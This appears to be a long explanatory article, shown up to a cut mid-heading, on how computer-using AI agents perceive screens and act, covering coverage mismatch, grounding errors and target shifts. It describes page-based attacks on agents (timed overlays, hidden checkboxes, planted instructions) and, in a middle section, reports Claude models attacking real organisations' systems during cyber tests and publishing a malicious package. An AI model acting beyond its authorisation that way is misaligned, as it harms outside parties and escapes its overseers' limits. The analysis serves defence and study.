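# Mismatch between what AI agents observe and what their actions affect, and why changing environments break the perception-action loop

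## How a computer-using agent sees and acts

A computer-using agent is an AI model that operates software through the interface built for people. It clicks, types and scrolls in a browser, on a desktop or on a phone to carry out a task that a user has described in ordinary words, such as "buy the blue kettle if it costs less than £30". The model has no direct connection to the screen or mouse, so a surrounding program, called the harness, captures some record of the screen and sends it to the model. The model returns a description of an action, and the harness performs that action on the machine. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build such agents on Gemini models, tells them to send a screenshot with the task and capture a new one after each action. This cycle, called the perception-action loop, repeats until the task ends.

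### The loop in symbols

The state, s, is everything true of the environment at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it. For an online shop, the state includes the visible page, the part of the page below the edge of the window, the basket on the shop's server and the number of kettles left in the warehouse. The observation, o, is the part or rendering of the state that the agent receives. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this relation as o = O(s) in *Atomicity for Agents*, a security study of browser agents. The observation space is all the observations the agent could receive, and the action space is all the actions it can issue. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, observations include the contents of the clipboard and the titles of the open windows as well as the screen.

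Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCUA*, treat computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. Leaving out the parts that matter only for training, it comes to three lines:

$$o_t = O(s_t)$$
$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$$
$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here g is the task, a is an action and P describes how the environment responds to that action. The policy π is the rule that turns the task and the history so far into an action. In practice, it is the model together with its instructions. The policy uses the history because a single observation may lack something the agent needs, such as a price it read two pages earlier.

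The third line assumes that the state changes only when the agent acts. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption for the six websites its researchers built to test agents in different languages, which is reasonable because they control the sites. The assumption is false for a live shop page, so *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) writes the screen as s(t), a function of clock time, which changes on its own as well as in response to the agent. A single step of the loop then spans several seconds, and the page at the end of the step may differ from the one the agent observed.

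### What the agent receives

The simplest observation is a screenshot. It shows whatever the browser or desktop has drawn, including layout, colour, pictures and charts. It leaves out the part of the page outside the window and doesn't show what each element does. Kulikowski and More point out in *Build agent-friendly websites* that an agent can find a button in a screenshot and still have no information about what the button triggers.

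A browser also holds every page as a tree of elements, called the Document Object Model (DOM), which scripts can modify while the page is open. An agent can receive this tree as text. The DOM includes hidden elements and text far below the window's edge, and its nesting can show which elements belong together. For example, a button inside a product's container probably belongs to that product. But the DOM can mislead an agent about how an element looks and what it does, because web developers often use styling and scripts to make a plain container element work as a button, and the element's name doesn't reflect this.

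The DOM is also big. Schiepanski and Piël (2025) report in *Beyond Pixels* that the DOMs of some real pages exceed a megabyte, which they estimate at around a million tokens (the units in which models read input and providers charge for it), compared with a few thousand for a screenshot. They wrote an algorithm that shrinks the DOM to roughly the size of a screenshot. On 52 captured pages, GPT-4o picked the right elements 67% of the time from the shrunken DOM and 65% from a labelled screenshot. The sample is too small to show that either is better, but the result suggests that the agent doesn't need most of the DOM.

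The accessibility tree sits between the two. Browsers derive it from the DOM for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users, and it keeps mainly the roles, names and states of a page's elements. Desktops have accessibility trees too, and *DSAgentBench* (2026) reads them through AT-SPI, the accessibility interface of Linux desktops. The tree is compact and precise where it exists. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for its browser agent, lists content for which the tree often has no useful entry, including interfaces that a script draws on a canvas, embedded video, remote desktops and frames from other websites. For similar reasons, *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that spans several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main experiments, and it describes a recent trend in that direction.

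Many agents combine these. A common combination, set-of-marks, is a screenshot on which the harness has drawn a number over each control.

### What the agent can do

A coordinate action targets a position on the screen, whatever is there. It can reach anything visible, including a canvas, and it can drag. *SCALECUA* (2026) trains agents that act only through mouse actions at given coordinates, keystrokes and scrolling.

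An element action targets an identified page element, so the agent does not have to estimate the element's position, and the action still works after the layout shifts. It cannot target anything that has no entry in the accessibility tree or the DOM.

Agents can also act without the pointer, through scripts and function calls. An agent may write a short program that fills in twenty fields, or run a shell command that renames a folder of files. Chen and colleagues' agent runs shell commands as well as clicking. Each observation it receives combines a screenshot with the text output of the previous command, because a command can change files that the screenshot doesn't show. Giving the untrained base model a shell as well as the mouse lowered its success on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, from 38.8% to 18.4%. After training with both, it reached 53.6%. Websites can also publish functions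 for agents to call, such as "add to basket", through WebMCP, a proposed web standard that Chrome offers on a trial basis.

### One step on a shop page

Take an invented shop page in a window 1,280 pixels wide and 800 high. It shows a blue kettle, the price £24 and a green "Buy" button, 120 pixels wide and 40 high, with its centre 940 pixels from the left and 440 from the top. The same button, and the same click, take three forms:

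| Observation | The button as the agent receives it | The click it issues |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | a green rectangle with the letters "Buy" | `click x=940, y=440` |
| Accessibility tree | `button "Buy" [ref_7]` | `click ref_7` |
| DOM | `<button id="buy" data-item="K204">Buy</button>` | `click #buy` |

If the agent works from screenshots, the harness captures the window and sends the image to the model with the user's instruction. The model reads the price, compares it with the £30 limit and decides to buy. It must then turn "click Buy" into a position on the screen, a step researchers call grounding. The image comes with no coordinates, so the model has to estimate them. Gemini models, like the agents in *SCALECUA*, give positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, where the centre of the Buy button is (734, 550). The harness converts this to a position in the real window and, after rounding,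 clicks at (939, 440). A one-pixel error doesn't matter on a button this size.

The browser finds the topmost element at that point and sends it the click. If that element is the Buy button, its script sends an order to the shop's server. The sample code in Google's guide then waits up to five seconds for the page to load, plus one more second, before the harness takes the next screenshot. That screenshot may show the words "Order placed".

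With the accessibility tree, the model returns `ref_7` instead of estimating a position. The harness created that reference when it read the page, and it keeps a table that links each reference to an element. It looks up `ref_7` in the table and clicks the matching element. Both routes can lead to a click on something other than the button the model chose, for different reasons. In all three forms, the agent is also missing much of the state, such as whether the warehouse sold its last kettle a minute ago.

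### Which systems work which way

As of late 2026, the large American developers offer several of these combinations side by side. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lets Claude models operate a desktop using only screenshots and coordinates, with 17 possible actions. Anthropic's browser tool has 27 actions by default and can click by reference or by coordinates. The company advises using references where a page has a usable accessibility tree and coordinates elsewhere. OpenAI has one toolset that uses screenshots with mouse and keyboard and another that reads page text and operates named controls. For GPT-6 Astra, it instead recommends having the model write code that drives the interface. Google's tool uses screenshots and grid positions to operate browsers, phones and desktops. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a consumer agent that works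 across a user's open tabs. Playwright's *Snapshots* documents a widely used connector between models and browsers, which returns accessibility trees by default and reserves screenshots for pages where appearance matters.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 2,910 short tasks under several interfaces, with each task built around one web control, such as a date picker or a slider. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% when it had a screenshot plus the accessibility tree and clicked by element, but 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and clicked by coordinate. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the screenshot alone, 83.8% against 81.5%, but on moderately cluttered pages it did worse that way, 72.6% against 82.3%. Because the two interfaces differ in both what the agent observes and how it acts, the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. The results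 also predate the current models, and the weakness with screenshots alone may have shrunk further since. No interface was best for every type of control. Browser-Use, a separate framework that acts mostly on DOM elements, did best on text editors and worst on drag-and-drop, because its actions could not reproduce a real drag.

### Looking once, then acting

A person reaching for a button keeps watching it and stops if an advert slides in. An ordinary agent can't do this because its model works from a finished image or text, which doesn't update while the model computes. Jiang and colleagues put this delay at seconds and sometimes longer, and the page keeps running in the meantime. Browsers treat the agent's clicks like any others and offer outside programs no standard way to freeze a page while they compute. People never needed such a feature, and it would break the responsiveness that modern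 sites depend on.

The agent also doesn't usually choose when to look again. In the conventional loop, according to *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, the harness waits a fixed time after each action and then captures the screen, regardless of what has happened in between. Some systems look even less often, to save time and money. Anthropic's desktop tool lets the model send a batch of actions, such as a click followed by typing, from a single screenshot, and the text goes into whatever the click selected. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after every step.

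Agents take longer than people to complete whole tasks. On the tasks used by Guan and colleagues, people took 4.8 seconds on average, while the fastest combination of model and interface took 3.7 times as long and the slowest 21.5 times. These models dated from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may be faster. Experiments in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) confirm that even a correct choice can fail if the screen changes before the click lands.

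### Accidents, attacks and who can change the page

The same mechanism can cause an accidental failure or serve an attack, in which someone prepares the page to make the agent do something its user never wanted. Jiang and colleagues describe the front page of Forbes, where an advert loads a little after the articles and partly covers them, so that an agent's click on an article can open the advert instead. Forbes presumably didn't intend to mislead agents, but an attacker could time the same overlay on purpose, and the agent would receive the same pixels. Some defences can address both cases. For example, Chrome's agent is designed to ask the user before a purchase, and Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, presents such checks as protection against both the model's own mistakes and hostile input.

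What an attacker can do depends on which part of the screen they control. A site's owner controls nearly everything on it, including the text, layout, scripts, timing and server replies. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who runs a site the agent visits but has no access to the agent, the model or the browser.

An advertiser usually controls only a frame within the page. Browsers isolate such frames through the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* explains as a barrier between websites that do not trust each other. A screenshot removes this separation because it combines the advert and the shop in one picture. Chrome's design, as Parker describes it, withholds from the model any frame unrelated to the task, so the agent receives less than the user sees.

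Other users of a site control even less, typically the text of a review or comment. They cannot move the Buy button, but their text reaches the model along with everything else. This can also happen through WebMCP. Google (2026) warns that a function on a trustworthy site may return other people's comments containing instructions planted for the agent.

On a desktop or phone, other programs can also interfere. A notification or new window from one of them can cover the shop page or take keyboard input away from it.

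## What counts as a mismatch between seeing and acting

The harness captures observations and carries out actions by separate means, which may not cover the same things. When they don't, the agent has a coverage mismatch. This can happen even if the page never changes and the model makes no errors.

### The definition

At a given moment in the loop, let I be the set of things the agent can identify from its observation, and E the set of things its next action could change. "Things" means controls, values, files, accounts and anything else in the state. Something counts as identifiable only if a careful reader with the same observation, the same history and ordinary knowledge could tell that it is there and roughly what acting on it would do, so receiving its pixels is not enough. E includes indirect effects, such as the charge to a bank card that follows a click on "Buy".

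The two sets almost never coincide, and usually this doesn't matter. The agent can read the price of the kettle and can't change it, which is as it should be. The click on "Buy" also adds a line to the shop's server log, and nobody minds. So the definition needs two more sets: N, the things the task needs the agent to operate, and C, the things whose change would matter to the user or to somebody else. A coverage mismatch exists when either of these sets has something in it:

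$$\text{seen but not operable} = (I \cap N) \setminus E$$
$$\text{affected but not seen} = (E \cap C) \setminus I$$

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", and the backslash means "leaving out whatever is in".

Suppose the kettle page has a ticked box for a £6-a-month protection plan below the edge of the window. An agent that works from a screenshot clicks "Buy" and also buys the plan, which it couldn't see. An agent that receives the whole DOM can read about the box before clicking, so for that agent there is no mismatch. There is also a mismatch if the shop asks customers to drag a slider to confirm an order and the agent can see the slider but can only click, not drag. Whether there is a mismatch therefore depends on what the agent can observe and do, as well as on the page.

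### Neighbouring problems

Partial observability means only that the observation leaves out some of the state, which is true for every computer-using agent and every person. An agent buying the kettle can't see a rival shop's price, but this isn't a mismatch because the purchase doesn't change that price. When an action affects something the agent can't see, the mismatch does involve partial observability. But a mismatch can also occur without it, since an agent that observes the entire state still can't move the slider if it has no way to drag.

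If the protection plan is in the screenshot and the model overlooks it, that is a model error rather than a mismatch, because the information was available. The careful reader in the definition is meant to separate the two, but the distinction is unclear when print is so small that only some readers could make it out.

A page may also use a format or layout that was rare in the model's training data. The model may then do badly even though the page contains everything it needs. More training or a more familiar format could fix that, while a coverage mismatch calls for changing what the model observes or what actions it can take.

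*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader term, "perception–execution mismatch", for any plan based on an outdated or manipulated view of the screen. This includes timing failures and deceptive pages, which can occur even when what the agent observes matches what its actions can affect. A click that lands on a different element from the one the agent chose is also separate from the mismatch discussed here.

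### Hard cases

**A canvas application.** Some browser programs draw their whole interface on a canvas, which the accessibility tree leaves out. Whether this is a mismatch depends on how the agent observes and how it acts:

| | Acts by coordinate | Acts by element |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a screenshot | Sees the drawing and can change it | Sees the drawing and can't change it |
| Receives only the accessibility tree | Can change the drawing without seeing it | Neither sees nor changes it |

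An agent that reads the tree and acts by element can't do this task, but it has no mismatch, because it can neither see the canvas nor act on it. The distinction is useful because this agent can't ruin the drawing, whereas an agent that reads the tree and clicks by coordinate can.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reproduces two accessibility trees for the same shop-administration page. In the detailed one, item 10 is a link with an empty name. The simpler one skips from item 9 to item 12. An agent with only the detailed tree can click item 10 but can't tell what the click will do, so it may affect something important that the tree doesn't show. If the agent has only the simpler tree, it doesn't learn that the link exists. The agents in that study also received a screenshot, in which an icon might show what the link does.

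**A collapsed panel or an unloaded list.** *CI4A* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes folded panels and lists that load on demand as state that agents can't perceive directly, so they spend steps opening them. Usually this isn't a mismatch, because the agent can neither see nor act on the contents until the panel opens, and it can both see and click the heading that opens it. It becomes a mismatch when an action affects items the agent can't see, for example when "Select all" followed by "Delete" removes 300 messages of which the page had loaded 20. *CI4A* also describes fields that accept only certain values, such as one date format, without displaying the rule. The agent can see and operate such a field but can't tell which entries it will reject.

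An agent that reads HTML, the text from which the browser builds the DOM, can have the opposite problem. The text may include the folded contents, but clicking on them fails. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) counted errors of this sort, in which the agent chose an element that was hidden by the page's styling, disabled, or covered by another element.

**A control that appears only on hover.** A delete icon may appear only while the pointer rests on a row. An agent with a hover action can reveal the icon in one more step, as with the folded panel. Without that action, an agent that reads the DOM may find the icon there but have no way to make it appear. An agent that clicks by coordinate may click the icon by accident, because moving the pointer to the row can make the icon appear under it after the screenshot was taken.

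### What one missing element can do

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, tested what happens when an element disappears from the observation but stays on the page. They started with successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. At a chosen step, they deleted everything the model had identified as relevant to its action from the agent's input, then let the agent continue. If the task failed in both of two runs, they searched for the smallest deletion that still caused the failure.

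That deletion was a single item in 80% of the 59 cases, and could be as small as the text on one button. On WebLinx, which tests single browsing steps, it was a single item in 71% of 42 cases. WorkArena pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, so a program that shortens pages for the model can remove nearly all of a page without harm, or ruin the task by removing one line. The researchers define a shortening method's coverage as the share of cases in which it keeps the whole critical set. Coverage correlated strongly with task success, even after controlling for how much of the page each method kept.

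Agents also seem to cope with missing elements fairly often. Only 81 of the 321 sampled WorkArena steps went on to the search for a smallest deletion, which suggests that the agent found another way in many of the others. The method detects tasks that fail because an element is missing, but it doesn't detect things an agent changes without noticing.

### The keyboard-only study

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Berkeley and Michigan presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI, tested the opposite case, in which the agent keeps its view but loses some of its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer, such as making a chart in Excel or adding a ten-inch frying pan to a Walmart basket. With mouse and keyboard, it completed 47 of them (78.3%). With the keyboard alone, it completed 25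 (41.7%) and took twice as long per task. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 20% to zero.

The keyboard-only agent still received the full screen and worked from it, without access to the accessibility tree. TinyFish, which sells and writes about browser agents, therefore misreads the result when it cites it as evidence of what happens when agents depend entirely on structured page data.

The drop is not a pure measure of coverage mismatch either. The researchers had checked that every task could be done with only a keyboard, and the eight blind and low-vision participants, who used no mouse, completed about 85%. So the agent could in principle reach everything it needed over a whole task, but it could no longer reach a visible button in one action. It had to move there with the Tab and arrow keys, and each key press goes to whichever element has the keyboard focus.

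The agent often lost track of the focus and kept sending commands to the wrong application after a dialog opened. The blind participants heard which window was active from their screen reader, but the agent received no speech from the one it had running. So taking away the mouse also created cases where the agent affected things it had not identified. Some of these cases were probably model errors, since the screen shows where the focus is.

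The two conditions also differed in step limit and prompt. The keyboard-only agent was allowed 100 steps instead of 50, which should have helped it, but its prompt told it to assist a blind user, which may not have helped. Giving it a list of relevant keyboard shortcuts improved its results a little, so part of the deficit came from not knowing the shortcuts. The default agent's scores by category average 75% instead of the reported 78.3%, but this difference is too small to affect the conclusion. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and current models may lose less performance when limited to the keyboard.

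The researchers also ran the agent with the screen magnified to 150%, which narrows the observation and often leaves controls just out of view. They report 28.3% success overall, but in the text they say this agent completed only two tasks, which would be 3%. Because of this discrepancy, the direction of the effect is believable but its size is not. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents doing desktop tasks for blind users, found that success varied by application and suggests that the visibility of controls is part of the reason. The users chose which tasks to attempt, so their choices may partly explain the variation.

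### The tests that Claude took for a simulation

An agent can also be wrong about what is at the other end of a network connection. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test the model had to find a secret on a practice machine. The model was told in its instructions that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which systems the model could attack.

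Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It treated them as closer to operational failures because the models apparently believed that everything was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that reading in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now judged the behaviour misaligned.

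There was a real mismatch at the start, because the models had been told that their actions could not reach the public internet when they could. But the replies they received contained evidence that the systems they were reaching were real, and from then on the question is what the models did with that evidence.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each output from that run, by itself, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model's written reasoning had clearly labelled about 1% as real. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and they hadn't read the statement that there was no internet.

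Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If missing information had been the main cause, the added signs should have changed what the model did as well as what it said. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

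In one of the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. Some of its evidence did point to a simulation, but it read the evidence selectively, labelling 31% of it as real where a fresh copy labelled 66%. The model also had no command for abandoning a broken task. When Anthropic replayed the run with such a command, the model always used it within four turns of losing its practice target. In the other incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It couldn't see whether it had permission, and it proceeded much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

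Mismatch and misjudgment both contributed to the harm, but their shares can't be expressed as percentages. The misconfiguration was necessary for the harm, since Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. It explains how the models got onto the internet and perhaps their first steps there, but not why Mythos 5 continued through hundreds of further actions as the evidence accumulated. Such conduct can also occur without a misconfigured connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

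### AgentOccam and what followed

The idea that an agent's observations and actions deserve as much design work as its model goes back at least to *AGENTOCCAM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *AGENTOCCAM* used a single GPT-4-Turbo model with no worked examples and changed only its observations and available actions.

The researchers removed the actions for hovering, pressing key combinations, scrolling, controlling tabs, going forward a page, jumping to a web address and doing nothing. They added actions for taking notes, stopping with an answer, returning to the home page, and starting or abandoning a sub-plan. The agent received the whole page at once, so it didn't need to scroll. The researchers also merged each link with the text that repeated its label and turned tables and lists into compact text. From earlier pages, they kept only the elements the model had marked as important and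 those elements' neighbours in the tree. They dropped the history of earlier sub-plans.

On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, AgentOccam completed 43.1%, while a plain agent with the original observations and actions completed 16.5%. The best earlier system, SteP, completed 33.3%, and WebPilot, which appeared at about the same time as AgentOccam, completed 37.2%. The comparison with SteP is fairer because Yang and colleagues reran it with the same model and the same corrected scoring. WebPilot used GPT-4o, and they took its score from its own report.

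They also added the changes one at a time on 190 of the tasks:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 14.2% |
| Reduced set of actions | 25.8% |
| Whole page, no scrolling | 30.0% |
| Simplified page text | 34.7% |
| Selected elements from earlier pages | 36.8% |
| Planning actions, history limited to the current plan | 44.2% |

The first change brought the largest gain, but it also introduced the note-taking and home-page actions, so the gain can't be attributed to removal alone. Across the full benchmark, that change also raised the average number of steps per task from 6.2 to 13.3, so some of the improvement may come from the agent trying for longer. Simplifying the page text helped overall, but success on the 41 tasks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, fell from 36.6% to 22.0% at that stage.

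Yang and colleagues call their method "alignment" of the observation and action spaces, meaning that it makes them more like the text a model has learned from. This addresses unfamiliar inputs, but its effect on coverage was mixed. Loading the whole page let the agent see more of what its clicks could affect, while removing the hover action put some controls out of reach. Success still rose, so a higher benchmark score doesn't show that observation and action cover the same things.

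AgentOccam also outperformed the plain agent when both used a different model. Qiu and colleagues ran the two agents with GPT-5 on 182 WebArena tasks, on sites they had rebuilt with different interface components. AgentOccam completed 69.2% of the tasks, or 70.3% with screenshots added, while the plain agent completed 26.4%. Qiu and colleagues' own agent, which calls functions that the page's components expose, completed 86.3%.

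The advice to shorten observations has held up less well. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto et al.) compared the accessibility tree with HTML that included layout information and was more than eight times as long, on 330 WorkArena tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% with the tree and 73.3% with the HTML, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4% and 67.0%. The small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6% with the HTML and more often referred to elements that didn't exist. Agents using the HTML also made fewer clicks that another element intercepted. The researchers suspect that strong models used the information about which element lies on top, but they didn't test this separately.

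### Why a mismatch is also a security weakness

Mismatches can make tasks fail, and arguably they also endanger the user. If they only made tasks fail, they would be a nuisance that better engineering would gradually remove.

1. The agent acts with its user's authority. Jones and colleagues note that it inherits the user's logged-in session, including access to payments and account settings.
2. The computer carries out whatever valid action arrives. A mistaken click is as valid as a deliberate one, and the website often can't tell them apart.
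3. Some of what the action affects lies outside what the agent can identify. Jones and colleagues add that agents don't verify that a button does what its label promises. They worked mainly with OpenAI's Operator in 2025, so the gap may be narrower in current products.
4. Somebody other than the user, such as the site's owner or an advertiser, can decide what lies there.
5. That person may profit from the choice.

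An outsider can therefore sometimes use the user's authority for something that neither the user nor the agent chose. An agent that is merely incapable fails to buy the kettle, whereas a shop can get an agent with this weakness to buy the protection plan by deliberately placing the checkbox out of sight.

The argument applies to things an agent affects but does not see. Seeing something it cannot operate mostly limits what the agent can do, but it also creates an indirect risk, because a blocked agent may look for a more powerful route. In the Berkeley and Michigan study, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues saw Sonnet 4.5 complete tasks by typing commands at the command prompt when it might have opened the folder it needed. A command prompt can change far more of the machine than a folder window can.

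The main objection is that better models infer what they can't see. A well-informed agent knows that shops add protection plans to orders, just as an experienced shopper does. In WorkArena, agents apparently managed some steps without the deleted elements, which gives this objection some support.

But inference has a limit that no amount of capability removes. Let s₁ be a state in which "Buy" orders only the kettle and s₂ one in which it also orders the plan, and suppose that both produce the same observation after the same history. The policy then receives identical input and gives every action the same probability in both states. No model can buy in s₁ and refuse in s₂. It can only estimate the probability p of being in s₂ and decide whether the purchase is worth the risk. If the kettle is worth £5 more to the user than its price, and the unwanted plan would cost a net £72, buying makes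 sense only when

$$5(1-p) > 72p, \quad \text{that is, } p < 0.065$$

Among honest shops, p is a fairly stable frequency, and a better model will estimate it more accurately. A dishonest shop makes s₂ certain on its own page and deliberately looks like the honest ones. The model's best move is then to scroll down before it buys, because scrolling adds to what it observes.

The gains in *Read More, Think More* are consistent with this. The stronger models did better when they received more of the page, which supports giving good models full observations. But those results are little evidence of how well a model can reconstruct what is missing. A capable model may also fail to use what it does receive. Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real, yet went ahead in about as many replays as before.

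## How an action finds its target, and how it misses

An agent can observe everything its action will affect and still act on the wrong thing. The model returns only a short instruction, such as `click x=939, y=440`, and the harness and browser have to work out what it refers to. Jiang and colleagues call the result the action's binding:

$$\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$$

The binding of action a in state s is the concrete element or value that a refers to. The same action can have different bindings in different states, just as "the car outside number 12" can mean a Ford in the morning and a van at night.

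Two states matter for each action: s_c, when the harness captured the observation, and s_u, when the action takes effect. Let T be the target the model had in mind. The action reaches it if Bind(a, s_u) = T, and it can miss for two reasons:

$$\text{grounding error: } \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq T$$
$$\text{target shift: } \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) = T \ \text{ but } \ \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u) \neq T$$

A grounding error occurs when the model gets the button's location wrong, so its click would miss even if the page stayed the same. If the model reads the page correctly but the page changes before the click, the error is a target shift. Choosing the wrong kettle to buy is neither of these errors, because the click still lands on its intended target.

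### Coordinates, references and descriptions

A coordinate action binds to an element only when the click arrives. An element reference, such as `ref_7`, binds earlier, when the harness reads the page, and stays with that element even if it moves. A description, either in words ("the button named Buy") or in code (`#buy`), binds late, like a coordinate, because the harness searches the current page for a match when it acts.

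Jiang and colleagues compare this with an old problem in operating systems. A program checks a file by its path, then opens the same path and gets a different file because somebody has changed what the path leads to in the meantime. The usual remedy is to open the file once and keep using the open file. An element reference works roughly like the open file, while coordinates and descriptions are more like paths. The comparison isn't perfect, because a web page can delete the element a reference points to or change its label.

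### A button that moves 90 pixels

The centre of the Buy button on the invented shop page is 440 pixels from the top of the window. Another button of the same size, 90 pixels above it, orders two kettles for £44. After the harness captures the page, a banner 90 pixels high loads at the top and pushes everything down. The Buy button moves from the strip between 420 and 460 pixels to the strip between 510 and 550, and the two-kettle button moves into its old place.

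The coordinate click still lands at 440, in the middle of the two-kettle button, and the agent spends £44 when its limit is £30. Even a banner just over 20 pixels high would have made the click miss the Buy button. The browser reports no error because the click is valid.

With `ref_7`, the harness finds the same element lower down and clicks it there. But sites often rebuild part of a page when new content arrives, and a script may replace the old button with an identical new one. `ref_7` then refers to an element that no longer exists, so the harness returns an error. The agent has to read the page again, which takes an extra step but spends no money.

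A search for "the button named Buy" finds the button even if the site has rebuilt it. But if a banner ad for another product has its own Buy button, the search matches both. The harness may report the ambiguity, or it may click the first match, which could order the advertised product instead of the intended one.

| Action | The button only moves | The site also rebuilds it | The banner has its own "Buy" |
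|---|---|---|---|
| `click x=939, y=440` | Orders two kettles | Orders two kettles | Orders two kettles |
| `click ref_7` | Follows the button | Fails with an error | Follows the button |
| Click the button named "Buy" | Follows the button | Finds the new button | Ambiguous |

These results can depend on the harness. Some harnesses might renumber the controls each time. A close button on the banner would then shift every number by one, and `ref_7` would be a different control. If the banner covers the Buy button instead of pushing it down, a tool that looks up the element and clicks its centre will hit the banner, unless it first checks what is on top.

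None of the three methods catches a change in price. If the button stays where it is and the price beside it rises from £24 to £34, a click by any of the three methods still reaches the right button but breaks the user's limit. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues' definition covers values as well as elements. They found that both agents that act on elements and agents that use coordinates are vulnerable to changing pages.

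### Misreading a screen that stays still

Researchers measure grounding separately from the rest of the loop. They give a model a screenshot and an instruction, and count the answer as correct if the point it returns falls inside the target. The page can't change during the test, so every miss is a grounding error.

ScreenSpot-Pro, the most widely reported test of this kind, has 1,581 requests on high-resolution screenshots of professional software, where the icons are small and many look alike. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.8% on it and OS-Atlas-7B, a small model trained specifically for grounding, scored 18.9%. *MHVF* (2026) lists a later result of 49.7% for the same OS-Atlas model, using a better procedure and no further training. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores without tools of 92.7% for Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol,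 so the older scores don't show what a current agent can do.

Other tests leave more room for improvement. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) combined several openly available models into a system that led the official ScreenSpot-Pro leaderboard with 85.3%, though OpenAI published a higher score for Astra. The same approach reached 88.4% on OSWorld-G-Refined, which uses desktop screenshots, but only about 72% on UI-Vision, which has 5,479 instructions. *GroundingPI* (2026) warns that near-maximum scores on ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test, don't mean grounding is solved.

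At 92.7% accuracy per click, an agent would get through 20 independent clicks without a miss only 22% of the time (0.927²⁰). That estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary work, because most buttons are larger than the icons in ScreenSpot-Pro and an agent can often notice a miss and try again. But good grounding doesn't guarantee success. Astra's partial-credit score on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole desktop tasks, was 72.6%.

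Small icons account for many of the errors. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL found only 14.1% of the icons in computer-aided design software from a single view, and 40.6% after zooming in on selected parts of the screen. But zooming in may cut off the toolbar or panel that shows which of two similar icons is the right one. When Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady gave their main model the full screen and then a crop, the second step corrected 184 errors on ScreenSpot-Pro but made 42 correct answers wrong.

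Their system calls in a second model when these two looks disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, because the main model's zoomed answer was wrong in 40.3% of cases where the looks disagreed and 9.8% where they agreed. However, half of the system's remaining errors, 117 of 232, came from cases where the main model had given nearly the same wrong answer twice. An agent that double-checks a click by asking the same model again will miss these errors.

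Where a button sits on the screen also affects whether an agent can click it accurately. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ScreenHaystack*, placed the same icons at 1,600 positions on screenshots and found that each of five open models had "blind zones" where its accuracy fell. They then shifted screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, wrapping the part that left one side around to the other. Accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on average when the shift moved the target into a blind zone, but changed by less than one point when the target stayed outside. A likely cause is training data with few targets in those regions, since the researchers could create blind zones by removing such examples. The models were small to medium-sized, and larger commercial ones may not have the same weakness. If they do, a banner that moves a button into a blind zone could make an agent miss it even after taking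 a new screenshot.

### How reliable the underlying vision is

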